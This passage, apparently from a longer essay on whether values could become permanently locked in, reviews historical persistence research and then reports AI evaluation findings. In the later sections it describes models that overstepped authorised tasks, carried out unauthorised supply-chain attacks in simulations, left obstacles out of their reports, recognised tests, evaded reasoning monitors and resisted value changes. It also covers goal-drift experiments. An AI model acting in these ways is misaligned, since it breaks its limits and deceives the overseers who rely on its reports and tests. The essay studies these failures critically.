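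Here ρ is the share of a shock to a city's size that remains one period later, so a shock is permanent if ρ is 1 and gone by the next period if ρ is 0. To estimate ρ, Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per person to predict how much each city grew or shrank between 1940 and 1947. They then regressed the city's growth after the war on this predicted change. In their model, the coefficient equals ρ − 1. It was −1.048, so ρ was about zero, and the typical bombed city had regained its former share of the population by 1960. When they also allowed for growth before the war, about a quarter of the loss remained in 1960 and none in 1965.

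Davis and Weinstein estimate that the atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8% of the people in Hiroshima and 8.5% of those in Nagasaki, and the true losses were higher. Both cities still returned to their earlier growth trends, although Hiroshima took a little longer. In a follow-up study of 114 cities, they found that a typical city regained even the particular industries it had before the war.

*The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) compared 584 Vietnamese districts, a tenth of which received about 70% of the bombs. American commanders may have chosen targets for reasons that also affected later growth, so Miguel and Roland used each district's distance from the 17th parallel to predict how heavily it was bombed. Foreign powers had drawn this wartime border in 1954, and the heaviest fighting took place near it. By 2002, less than thirty years after the bombing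 ended, the study found no lasting harm to local consumption, literacy, infrastructure or population density, and no rise in poverty. Heavily bombed districts still consumed somewhat less in the early 1990s, but then caught up.

This method compares districts with each other, so it can't measure what the war did to Vietnam as a whole. In 2005, income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand. Miguel and Roland think the war may explain part of that gap, but the two countries differed in many other ways.

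Recovery from bombing isn't universal either. According to *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, but East German cities followed a different pattern. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) argues that American bombing still holds back the Laotian economy. Many of the bombs never exploded and still make fields dangerous. In Vietnam, by contrast, the state invested extra money in heavily bombed regions.

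Davis and Weinstein also found that the same regions of Japan tended to stay densely populated over thousands of years. They compared population density across 39 regions, using counts of archaeological sites for the earliest periods. Density in 1998 had a correlation of 0.53 with density in the Stone Age and 0.60 with density in 725, although Japan's population grew nearly a thousandfold between the Stone Age and 1998. They think the best explanation is that people have always wanted to live near rivers, coasts and plains. Bombs destroyed buildings but did not change the geography, so people had the same reasons as before to live and work in the bombed cities.

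Bombed cities can recover because lasting advantages, such as a harbour, survive the bombing. Their recovery is a good guide to the founders' constitution only if something equally durable draws politics back towards its earlier state. A constitution that changes who holds power, who owns land and what children learn to want alters the conditions that could have drawn politics back, much as moving the harbour would for a city.

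Even the Japanese result is consistent with a small permanent effect, since the margin of error allows for up to about 14% of the shock to have remained in 1960. Davis and Weinstein acknowledge that if a small part of each shock were permanent, cities would still seem to recover over a few decades, but the permanent parts could determine their sizes over thousands of years. Effects too small to matter much for city planning could therefore matter a great deal over a billion years.

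### Slave trades, forced labour and pogroms

Other economists have found effects that seem to last for centuries. Nathan Nunn (2008) found that the African countries that lost the most people to the slave trades tend to be poorer today. Melissa Dell (2010) studied the *mita*, which forced communities in Peru and Bolivia to send men to work in the mines from 1573 to 1812. She compared Peruvian households on either side of its old boundary and estimated that those inside still consume about 25% less.

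Attitudes may last even longer. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) found that German towns where people massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 gave the Nazi Party a larger share of their votes almost six centuries later. Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) found that Africans whose ancestors suffered most from slave raids trust their neighbours less.

The main criticism of these studies is that nearby places tend to be alike. A country's neighbours often share its climate, diseases, trade routes and wars, so a map of almost anything in the past may resemble a map of almost anything today. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate this with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town two unrelated numbers, one "historical" and one "modern", but made nearby towns similar in both. A standard test should find a connection by chance about 5%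 of the time, but it found one 38% of the time. With that much similarity between neighbours, the 250 towns give about as much information about an average as 12 independent towns would.

In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), Kelly examined 27 studies of historical persistence from leading journals and found that random numbers with a realistic geographical pattern often fitted the data as well as the historical variable did. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly then added simple controls for location to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

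In the newer paper, Conley and Kelly reanalyse one leading result from each of 30 studies. With simple controls for location, ten are no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. They then use more flexible controls and group the places into a few large blocks, usually four, so that hundreds of similar neighbours don't count as independent evidence. Only two of the 30 results remain significant. The table gives the p-values for the four studies above. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

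| Study | Sample | Original p-value | With simple location controls | With flexible controls and large blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn: slave exports and income | 52 countries | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.24 |
| Dell: *mita* and consumption | 1,477 households | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Voigtländer and Voth: pogroms and Nazi votes | 320 towns | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Nunn and Wantchekon: slave exports and trust | 17,644 people | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |

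The result on pogroms holds up best, but its p-value rises to 0.32 under another of Conley and Kelly's tests. Many effects also vary by region. In 18 of the 27 studies they could check, the effect ran in the opposite direction in at least one region.

Defenders of persistence have some good replies. The stricter test can easily miss real effects, because with four blocks an estimate has to be 3.2 times its standard error to count as significant, instead of the usual two. Controls for location may also remove part of the effect a study is trying to measure. If certain stretches of coast are poor today because slave traders took most of their captives from them, a control for being on those coasts would hide the connection. Conley and Kelly themselves say their results don't disprove any individual study. They think the effects of history could be huge or trivial, and that the available data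 aren't enough to tell which.

At least some researchers on both sides now agree that the statistical problem is real. Voth, who co-wrote the study of pogroms, also co-wrote *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions* (Becker, Boll and Voth 2025), a guide with free software for detecting and correcting an extreme form of the problem. The guide does not settle which older findings will hold up.

The published studies are therefore weaker evidence for persistence than they first appeared, but this is not evidence that effects fade. Even if all four studies are right, effects that last for centuries may disappear long before civilisation does. If an effect halves every 200 years, economists could still detect it after several centuries, but only about one part in a quadrillion would be left after ten thousand years.

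### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Geography draws people back to cities, but it isn't clear that anything similar draws societies back to particular values. One of MacAskill's main examples in *What We Owe the Future* is the abolition of slavery. As Kelsey Piper explains in her review of the same name, he argues that economic change didn't make abolition inevitable. An organised campaign got Britain to use its navy against the slave trade, and without that campaign slavery might have lasted until today.

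Historians disagree about how far economics explains abolition. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once its Caribbean sugar colonies were declining and its industrialists no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, so Britain acted against its economic interests. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown argued that many people disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it, and that the political crisis over American independence helped turn this dislike into a movement.

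If Drescher is right, falling profits did not end the British slave trade. But without the campaigners in London, someone else might still have ended it a little later. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, enslaved people in Haiti began a successful revolt in 1791, and Denmark decided in 1792 to ban its own slave trade. This suggests abolition did not depend on one group of campaigners. But these events all happened within a few years in societies that traded with one another and shared many ideas, so they are not independent cases. Slavery had existed for thousands of years before then without any lasting movement to abolish it everywhere.

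Piper can easily imagine slavery lasting decades or even centuries longer without the abolitionists. But she objects that ending it sooner still isn't an effect on the distant future. If someone else would have ended it a century later, the campaign spared the world a century of mass slavery. That was an immense achievement, but it mainly helped people who were already enslaved, and their children and grandchildren.

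A delay like this would matter far more during the AI transition. Suppose a moral reform would otherwise take another hundred years on average, and society's values have about a one-in-two-hundred chance per year of becoming permanent. That is a crude rate based on MacAskill's estimate for this century. If both chances stayed constant, bad values would have a one-in-three chance of becoming permanent before the reform happened. The case for treating abolition as a model for longtermists therefore depends on lock-in being near. Piper makes much the same point about all attempts to change people's values for the sake of the far future.

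### Doctrines that last while their content changes

One of MacAskill's examples of lasting influence is Confucianism, which has survived for about 2,500 years. He compares Chinese thought to molten glass in a passage quoted in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022). It could have taken many shapes during the Hundred Schools of Thought, several centuries in which many philosophies competed. By the time of the Song dynasty, which began in 960, it had hardened, and large changes were much more difficult.

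The Confucianism that became established was quite different from what Confucius had taught. Han dynasty scholars combined his ethics with theories about the cosmos, and emperors used the result to support their rule. In the twelfth century, Zhu Xi built a new system around the idea of an underlying principle in all things, partly in response to Buddhism. His commentaries later became the basis of the civil service examinations. These lasted until 1905, and candidates who thought they were studying Confucius were also learning ideas from more than 1,500 years after his death.

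The Mormon reversal on polygamy happened much faster, but there too a religion changed what it taught and kept its name. Piper asks how many people have founded institutions that outlived them but came to hold values unlike those of their founders. So even if officials still swear loyalty to the founders' constitution in ten thousand years, the loss it caused may have ended long before. The loss could also outlast the constitution, if a later government scraps it but the same families keep nearly all the power.

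Schliesser doubts that societies start out flexible and harden with age. He notes that the Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, when China was divided among rival kingdoms, and suggests that the absence of an empire helps many values to coexist. He adds that most of MacAskill's cases of long-lasting values resulted from conquest, and that MacAskill offers no way to measure how flexible a society is. If Schliesser is right, political unity might harden a society's values, but the passage of time alone won't. That supports both his case for preventing empires and the view that a world government would be especially good at making its values last.

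Confucianism is also a biased example, because people choose such examples from the doctrines that survived. Suppose people founded a thousand doctrines 2,500 years ago, and each had a one-in-400 chance per year of dying out. The doctrines would last 400 years on average, but we would expect about two of them to survive today. So a few traditions can be very old even if most die out much sooner. The same bias affects political examples. Piper regards the founding of the United States as one of history's greatest longtermist successes, but she asks how many people founded governments with similar hopes and failed, including several in France around the same time.

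### Dictators and old age

The Forethought paper on lock-in cites Sandberg's estimate that a cure for ageing would give the average dictator only about four more years. Very long reigns would still be rare if the other dangers stayed the same. If dictators who didn't age ruled for 16 years on average and faced the same risk of losing power every year, only about one in 520 would last a century, and practically none would last a thousand years.

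However, the gain could vary widely between rulers. An average of four years could mean that one dictator in ten rules for forty more years while the other nine gain nothing. The dictator who gains forty years matters most for lock-in, because he is already secure against almost everything except old age. The founders would be that secure if loyal AI systems ran their army and police.

The estimate also can't show how people would behave if they knew a ruler would never grow old. Officials might stop preparing for the succession and become more loyal. Ambitious heirs might lose patience and organise a coup.

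Caplan's claim that succession caused most ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China is compatible with Sandberg's figure. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released many prisoners and later denounced his crimes. China began market reforms within a few years of Mao's death in 1976. These were only two of the hundreds of times that dictators have lost power, so they hardly affect an average, but they changed the lives of hundreds of millions of people. Ageing may therefore be one of the main ways that the most secure dictatorships change, even if it does little to shorten the typical one.

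### From centuries to a billion years

Historical records are far too short to show that an institution's yearly risk of ending is low enough to make it permanent. If an institution has lasted 2,500 years, its yearly risk could still have been as high as one in 830, since an institution with that risk would survive that long about 5% of the time. A regime needs a yearly risk no higher than one in 1.4 billion to have at least an even chance of lasting a billion years. We would have to watch it survive for more than four billion years to establish a risk that low with the same confidence by observation alone.

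The past may also be a poor guide if people can remove the causes of change, as MacAskill and the Forethought paper argue. One of the paper's examples is Japan, which almost entirely gave up guns while it was isolated from the rest of the world. Isolation protected this policy until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the Japanese government began to rearm. A world government would have no stronger outsider to force such a reversal.

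This argument explains why evidence of past change might not apply in future, but it isn't evidence that permanent stability is possible. No society has come close to permanence, and even the most durable doctrines have changed greatly, so the case for expecting it depends on AI stabilizing a society in a way that writing, religion and empire never did.

The best evidence that the effects of early losses fade comes from places where nearly everyone wanted recovery. Nobody was trying to keep Hiroshima in ruins, whereas the founders' heirs would have every reason to keep the constitution in force and the means to punish anyone who tried to repeal it. A closer comparison would be a set of similar societies whose rulers had deliberately entrenched different rules, but nobody has centuries of good data on such a set.

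Many Britons came to oppose a slave trade that enriched their own country, which is encouraging for people who trust in moral reflection. But few slaveholders gave up slavery because long reflection had changed their minds. Ending slavery took revolts, votes, naval force and, in the United States, a civil war. Most of that pressure came from people the slaveholders did not control, and a secure world government might face no pressure from outside its control.

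Abolition is also some evidence against the view that competition decides everything. If Drescher is right, slavery was still profitable when Britain, then the world's leading naval power, turned against its own slave trade. Britain remained a leading power for another century, so it was evidently able to act on its values at considerable cost despite competition. Defenders of the competitive view can reply that a century is too short for a small disadvantage to matter, but then they can't use the last few centuries as strong evidence for their view either.

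## Whether AI systems keep their values over time

Past governments provide no evidence on whether AI officials would keep a constitution in force, but researchers can test current AI systems. The case for permanence requires that developers can give such systems the goals they intend, and that those goals survive long tasks, new information and upgrades. In 2025 and 2026, developers still had obvious trouble giving systems the intended goals. The evidence on whether goals survive is more favorable, although some of the ways models fail would matter a great deal to the founders.

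### Giving a model the intended goals

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

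The same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards finished work may encourage both persistence and overstepping, since an agent that ignores a restriction will often finish more tasks.

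Different tests can also give opposite results for the same model. OpenAI built one test after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

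The UK's AI Security Institute found the reverse in its own simulations, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which was given a smaller set of tests, did so in none. In some runs GPT-6 Astra carried on after being instructed that anything not listed was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then took it anyway.

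The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation. So we can't tell from the results how often it would do this in ordinary use. But they show that a perfect score on one test is a poor guide to behaviour in another situation. Even within a single test, a model that oversteps 3% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 100 trials without doing so. The founders would need to know what their officials would do in situations nobody had thought to test.

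OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after announcing that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. It had paused that training because an agent that was supposed to work offline had reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this agent was a different model. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

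*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the replacement. The replacement performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some cases it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time, so similar scores may hide worse behaviour. The founders would face this problem too, because they would have to rely on testing their officials and reading the officials' thoughts.

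### Holding a goal through a long task

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a trading account. Before each step it reads its context, which includes its instructions and a record of earlier steps. In experiments on goal drift, researchers check whether the agent's behaviour moves away from its instructions as this record grows. The stored model doesn't change during the task.

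Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of an imaginary investment firm's portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, and each step covered one quarter of trading. The agent then received news articles and emails from investors and staff that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but it was never ordered to change. The drift score is the difference between the share of the budget that went into stocks suited to the original goal and the same share in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

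All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A firmer instruction to pursue only that goal greatly reduced drift in every case. The most effective messages appealed to values developers had trained into the models. For example, an email about helping pension funds worked better than a blunt demand for profit.

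In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the temporary phase had lasted 64 steps, but it sometimes failed to sell the ones it already held. All the models were more likely to fail in this way than to make bad new purchases.

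Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the temporary phase with one long message repeating a single word fragment, so the length of the record didn't explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, the models did worse as the number of these replies grew. This suggests that agents drift mainly because they copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

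Newer models drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps. Better models have since replaced some of these, so the results may understate what is possible.

Ten runs of 30 steps give each model 300 simulated quarters, or 75 years. If every quarter carried the same independent risk of drift, this record would rule out a risk much above 1% per quarter at 95% confidence. A risk of 1% per quarter is about 4% per year, more than fifty million times too high for a regime to have an even chance of lasting a billion years.

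### What a successor picks up from the record

The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps, then gave its record to another model, which managed the portfolio for the next ten. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Models that reason at length before they act resisted the drift better, but some of them named the correct goal and still pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

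The handover was harder still after GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and then continued on its own for ten more after that goal should have ended. Most of the successors recognised the right goal and invested new money correctly, but they didn't sell what their predecessor had bought. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps. If the founders' first-come settlement rule were repealed, AI officials with the same habit might stop granting star systems under it but leave the old grants in place.

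An agent that copies its past behavior can also keep pursuing a goal after someone has changed it. In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then Menon and colleagues rewrote its original instructions to require low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length usually succeeded. So the habit that makes some agents abandon their instructions could make others resist a legitimate correction. If a later parliament amended the constitution, officials working from centuries of precedent might keep enforcing the old version.

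General obedience did not predict which models would be reliable. When a user's message contradicted the original instructions, Qwen3 followed the instructions more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, but it was among the models most easily led away from its instructions by another agent's record. The effect of such records also varied greatly between the trading simulation and a second one set in a hospital emergency room. A regime would therefore have to test its AI officials in each kind of work.

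### When training changes the model itself

Drift during a task disappears when someone restarts the model without the old record. Further training alters the stored model, so its effects survive a restart, and a change meant to improve one trait can affect others. GPT-6.1 Astra became better at completing difficult work but worse at respecting limits. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, yet in the British simulations it carried out more unauthorised attacks than the two older models. Part of that increase may be due to greater skill, since a weaker model can't complete an attack even if it tries.

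These comparisons between releases are rather crude evidence about values. They combine the effects of new training, greater ability and different testing conditions, and they don't show how much of an earlier model's character its successor keeps. Researchers have also found that models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values, which could make an early mistake harder to correct.

OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before it released the model, and it could keep offering the older one. If an AI official failed its tests after an upgrade, a regime could likewise go back to the previous version. No ruler could do this with a disloyal generation of human officials.

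### Beliefs that pass between people and models

A whole society's values could also become fixed without anyone planning it. Developers train models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer, and people then take some of their opinions from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that this loop could leave a population confidently committed to false beliefs.

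Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps making new, imperfect measurements and combines them with the AI's opinion. The AI forms its opinion from what people tell it. People treat that opinion as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views, so they count the same evidence again and again. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's view and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth if:

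(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, multiplying the three numbers gives exactly 1. For every unit of confidence the AI expresses, each person gains 0.1 units. The AI then counts a tenth of each person's gain, so its confidence rises by one unit again. If both weights are 0.11, each unit comes back as 1.21 units after one round trip, and after fifty it has become nearly 14,000. Genuine evidence accumulates only in proportion to time, so errors in the first few measurements outweigh everything people learn later.

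An AI with a hundred million users would exceed this limit with weights of just over 0.0001 if it treated the users as a hundred million separate witnesses. If it instead gives their average opinion the weight of one person, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means the false belief takes hold only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

The belief doesn't have to be permanent either, because it lasts only as long as the excessive trust does. By the same equations, if both weights later fell from 0.11 to 0.09, each round trip would preserve only 81% of the confidence built up by repetition. The 14,000 units would shrink to less than one after about 45 more round trips, and the group would start to approach the truth. But people who feel almost certain, and whose AI advisers agree with them, have little reason to become more sceptical. The model also leaves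 out conversations between people, fact-checking, and anything the AI can work out without relying on human opinion.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted about four topics from an online debating forum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group's opinions ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, opinions began in two opposing camps and converged near 0.9 after 200 rounds. However, the same model played everyone, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority. Real people might argue with the authority or stop listening to it.

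The third part of the study uses about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured their diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

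They also checked whether the trend changed direction when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend on that date would suggest that the new version caused it. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches, but for one switch the result depended on which measure they used. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

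This is weak evidence of a feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops happened and can't rule out other causes that coincided with the updates. OpenAI may not have trained its models on these conversations, although the researchers think the conversations resemble ChatGPT use in general. A narrower range of topics in people's messages doesn't prove that their beliefs have become more alike, let alone that those beliefs would resist contrary evidence.

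### Immortal things that still change

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that immortality would keep an AI's values stable. He notes that firms and cities outlive their members and still change, and that software "consistently rots". A program's code can stay the same for decades while the machines and other programs around it change. Engineers then have to alter the code to keep it useful, and their changes can introduce faults. A reader of Hanson's post added that firms decline as founders leave, valuable knowledge disappears, and the people who remain become complacent.

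Hanson also doubts what he calls value modularity, the idea that an AI's values would be separate enough from the rest of it to stay fixed while the rest changed. The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with his doubt. If the model's willingness to respect limits were a separate part, OpenAI could presumably have made the model more persistent without affecting that willingness.

In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose safeguards, such as regular resets to a tested state, that allow for officials whose goals sometimes change. They don't rely on modularity. No firm has been able to return its staff to an earlier state, so we can learn little from the history of firms about how well such resets would work.

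Resets can make a large difference even with imperfect officials. Suppose an official has a 1% chance of drifting at each step and never recovers by itself. Without resets, there is a 95% chance that it has drifted after 300 steps. If the institution resets it every five steps, it will spend about 3% of its time drifted.

But this assumes every reset gives the institution a clean start. Menon and colleagues found that a model with no history of drift could pick it up from another agent's record. A hundred fresh officials who read the same misleading record might therefore all make the same mistake. The institution could give them only the facts and leave out earlier decisions, so they would have no pattern to copy. Somebody would still have to decide which facts were relevant, and an official that had already drifted might do that badly.

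Resets also don't solve the part of Hanson's problem that comes from a changing world. An official restored to its original state after ten thousand years might understand the constitution perfectly but not know how to apply it to new technologies. The regime could limit change to avoid this, but that would make it somewhat less able to survive.

### What present failures imply

If the founders seized power with AI systems like those of 2026, they would have good reason to worry about their AI officials. Some would exceed their orders, leave problems out of their reports, or copy a predecessor's mistakes. The regime might fall within years, or its AI might begin to pursue something the founders never wanted. Neither outcome would guarantee people a better government, but a new regime may well be easier to change while its founders are still learning to control their officials.

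A regime that had survived for a century and invested heavily in stability would face a different problem from OpenAI's. OpenAI sells models to customers who want difficult work finished, and it competes with Anthropic, which was days away from selling shares to the public when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. OpenAI released that model less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A government without rivals could tolerate AI officials that ask for permission too often, and could use the same model for centuries.

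The Forethought paper says that very stable institutions may not be possible as soon as AGI arrives, because developing the right kind of AI could take additional time. Failures in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against permanence, unless they come from something that more effort can't fix. Successes are also weak evidence for permanence, because 75 simulated years of loyal share trading cover very little of what a permanent government would have to do.

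### Experiments that would tell more

Future studies could measure how the risk of drift changes as an agent works for longer. Arike and colleagues recommend using longer and more complex tasks that don't require researchers to write much material by hand. A risk per step that kept falling over thousands of steps would support the idea that a goal can become more secure with time. If the risk stayed constant, an institution would have to depend on resets and outside checks.

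Researchers could test those safeguards by running several simulated organisations for thousands of steps under the same pressures. One would never reset its agents, another would reset them but let them read the full record, and a third would reset them and give them only a factual summary. They could also secretly change the goals of a few agents and see how many the others caught. Measuring how often separate copies make the same mistake would be especially important, because voting works much less well when copies share errors.

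A similar experiment could study training over several generations. Each model would help train its successor, and researchers would compare the tenth version with the first in situations that the training had not covered. In a second group, researchers would train each new model on the original specification. If the first group drifted much further than the second, the founders would have to train each generation of AI officials on their original instructions instead of relying on the previous generation to do it.

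Qiu and colleagues propose randomised trials to measure the effects on society. AI companies could run large trials with their own users, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some people and not others. To test the whole feedback loop between users and models, a company could also train two versions of its next model, one with people's recent conversations and one without, and assign users to them at random. If beliefs became more alike only among people using the first version, that would be much stronger evidence of the loop than a change in trend on the day of an update.
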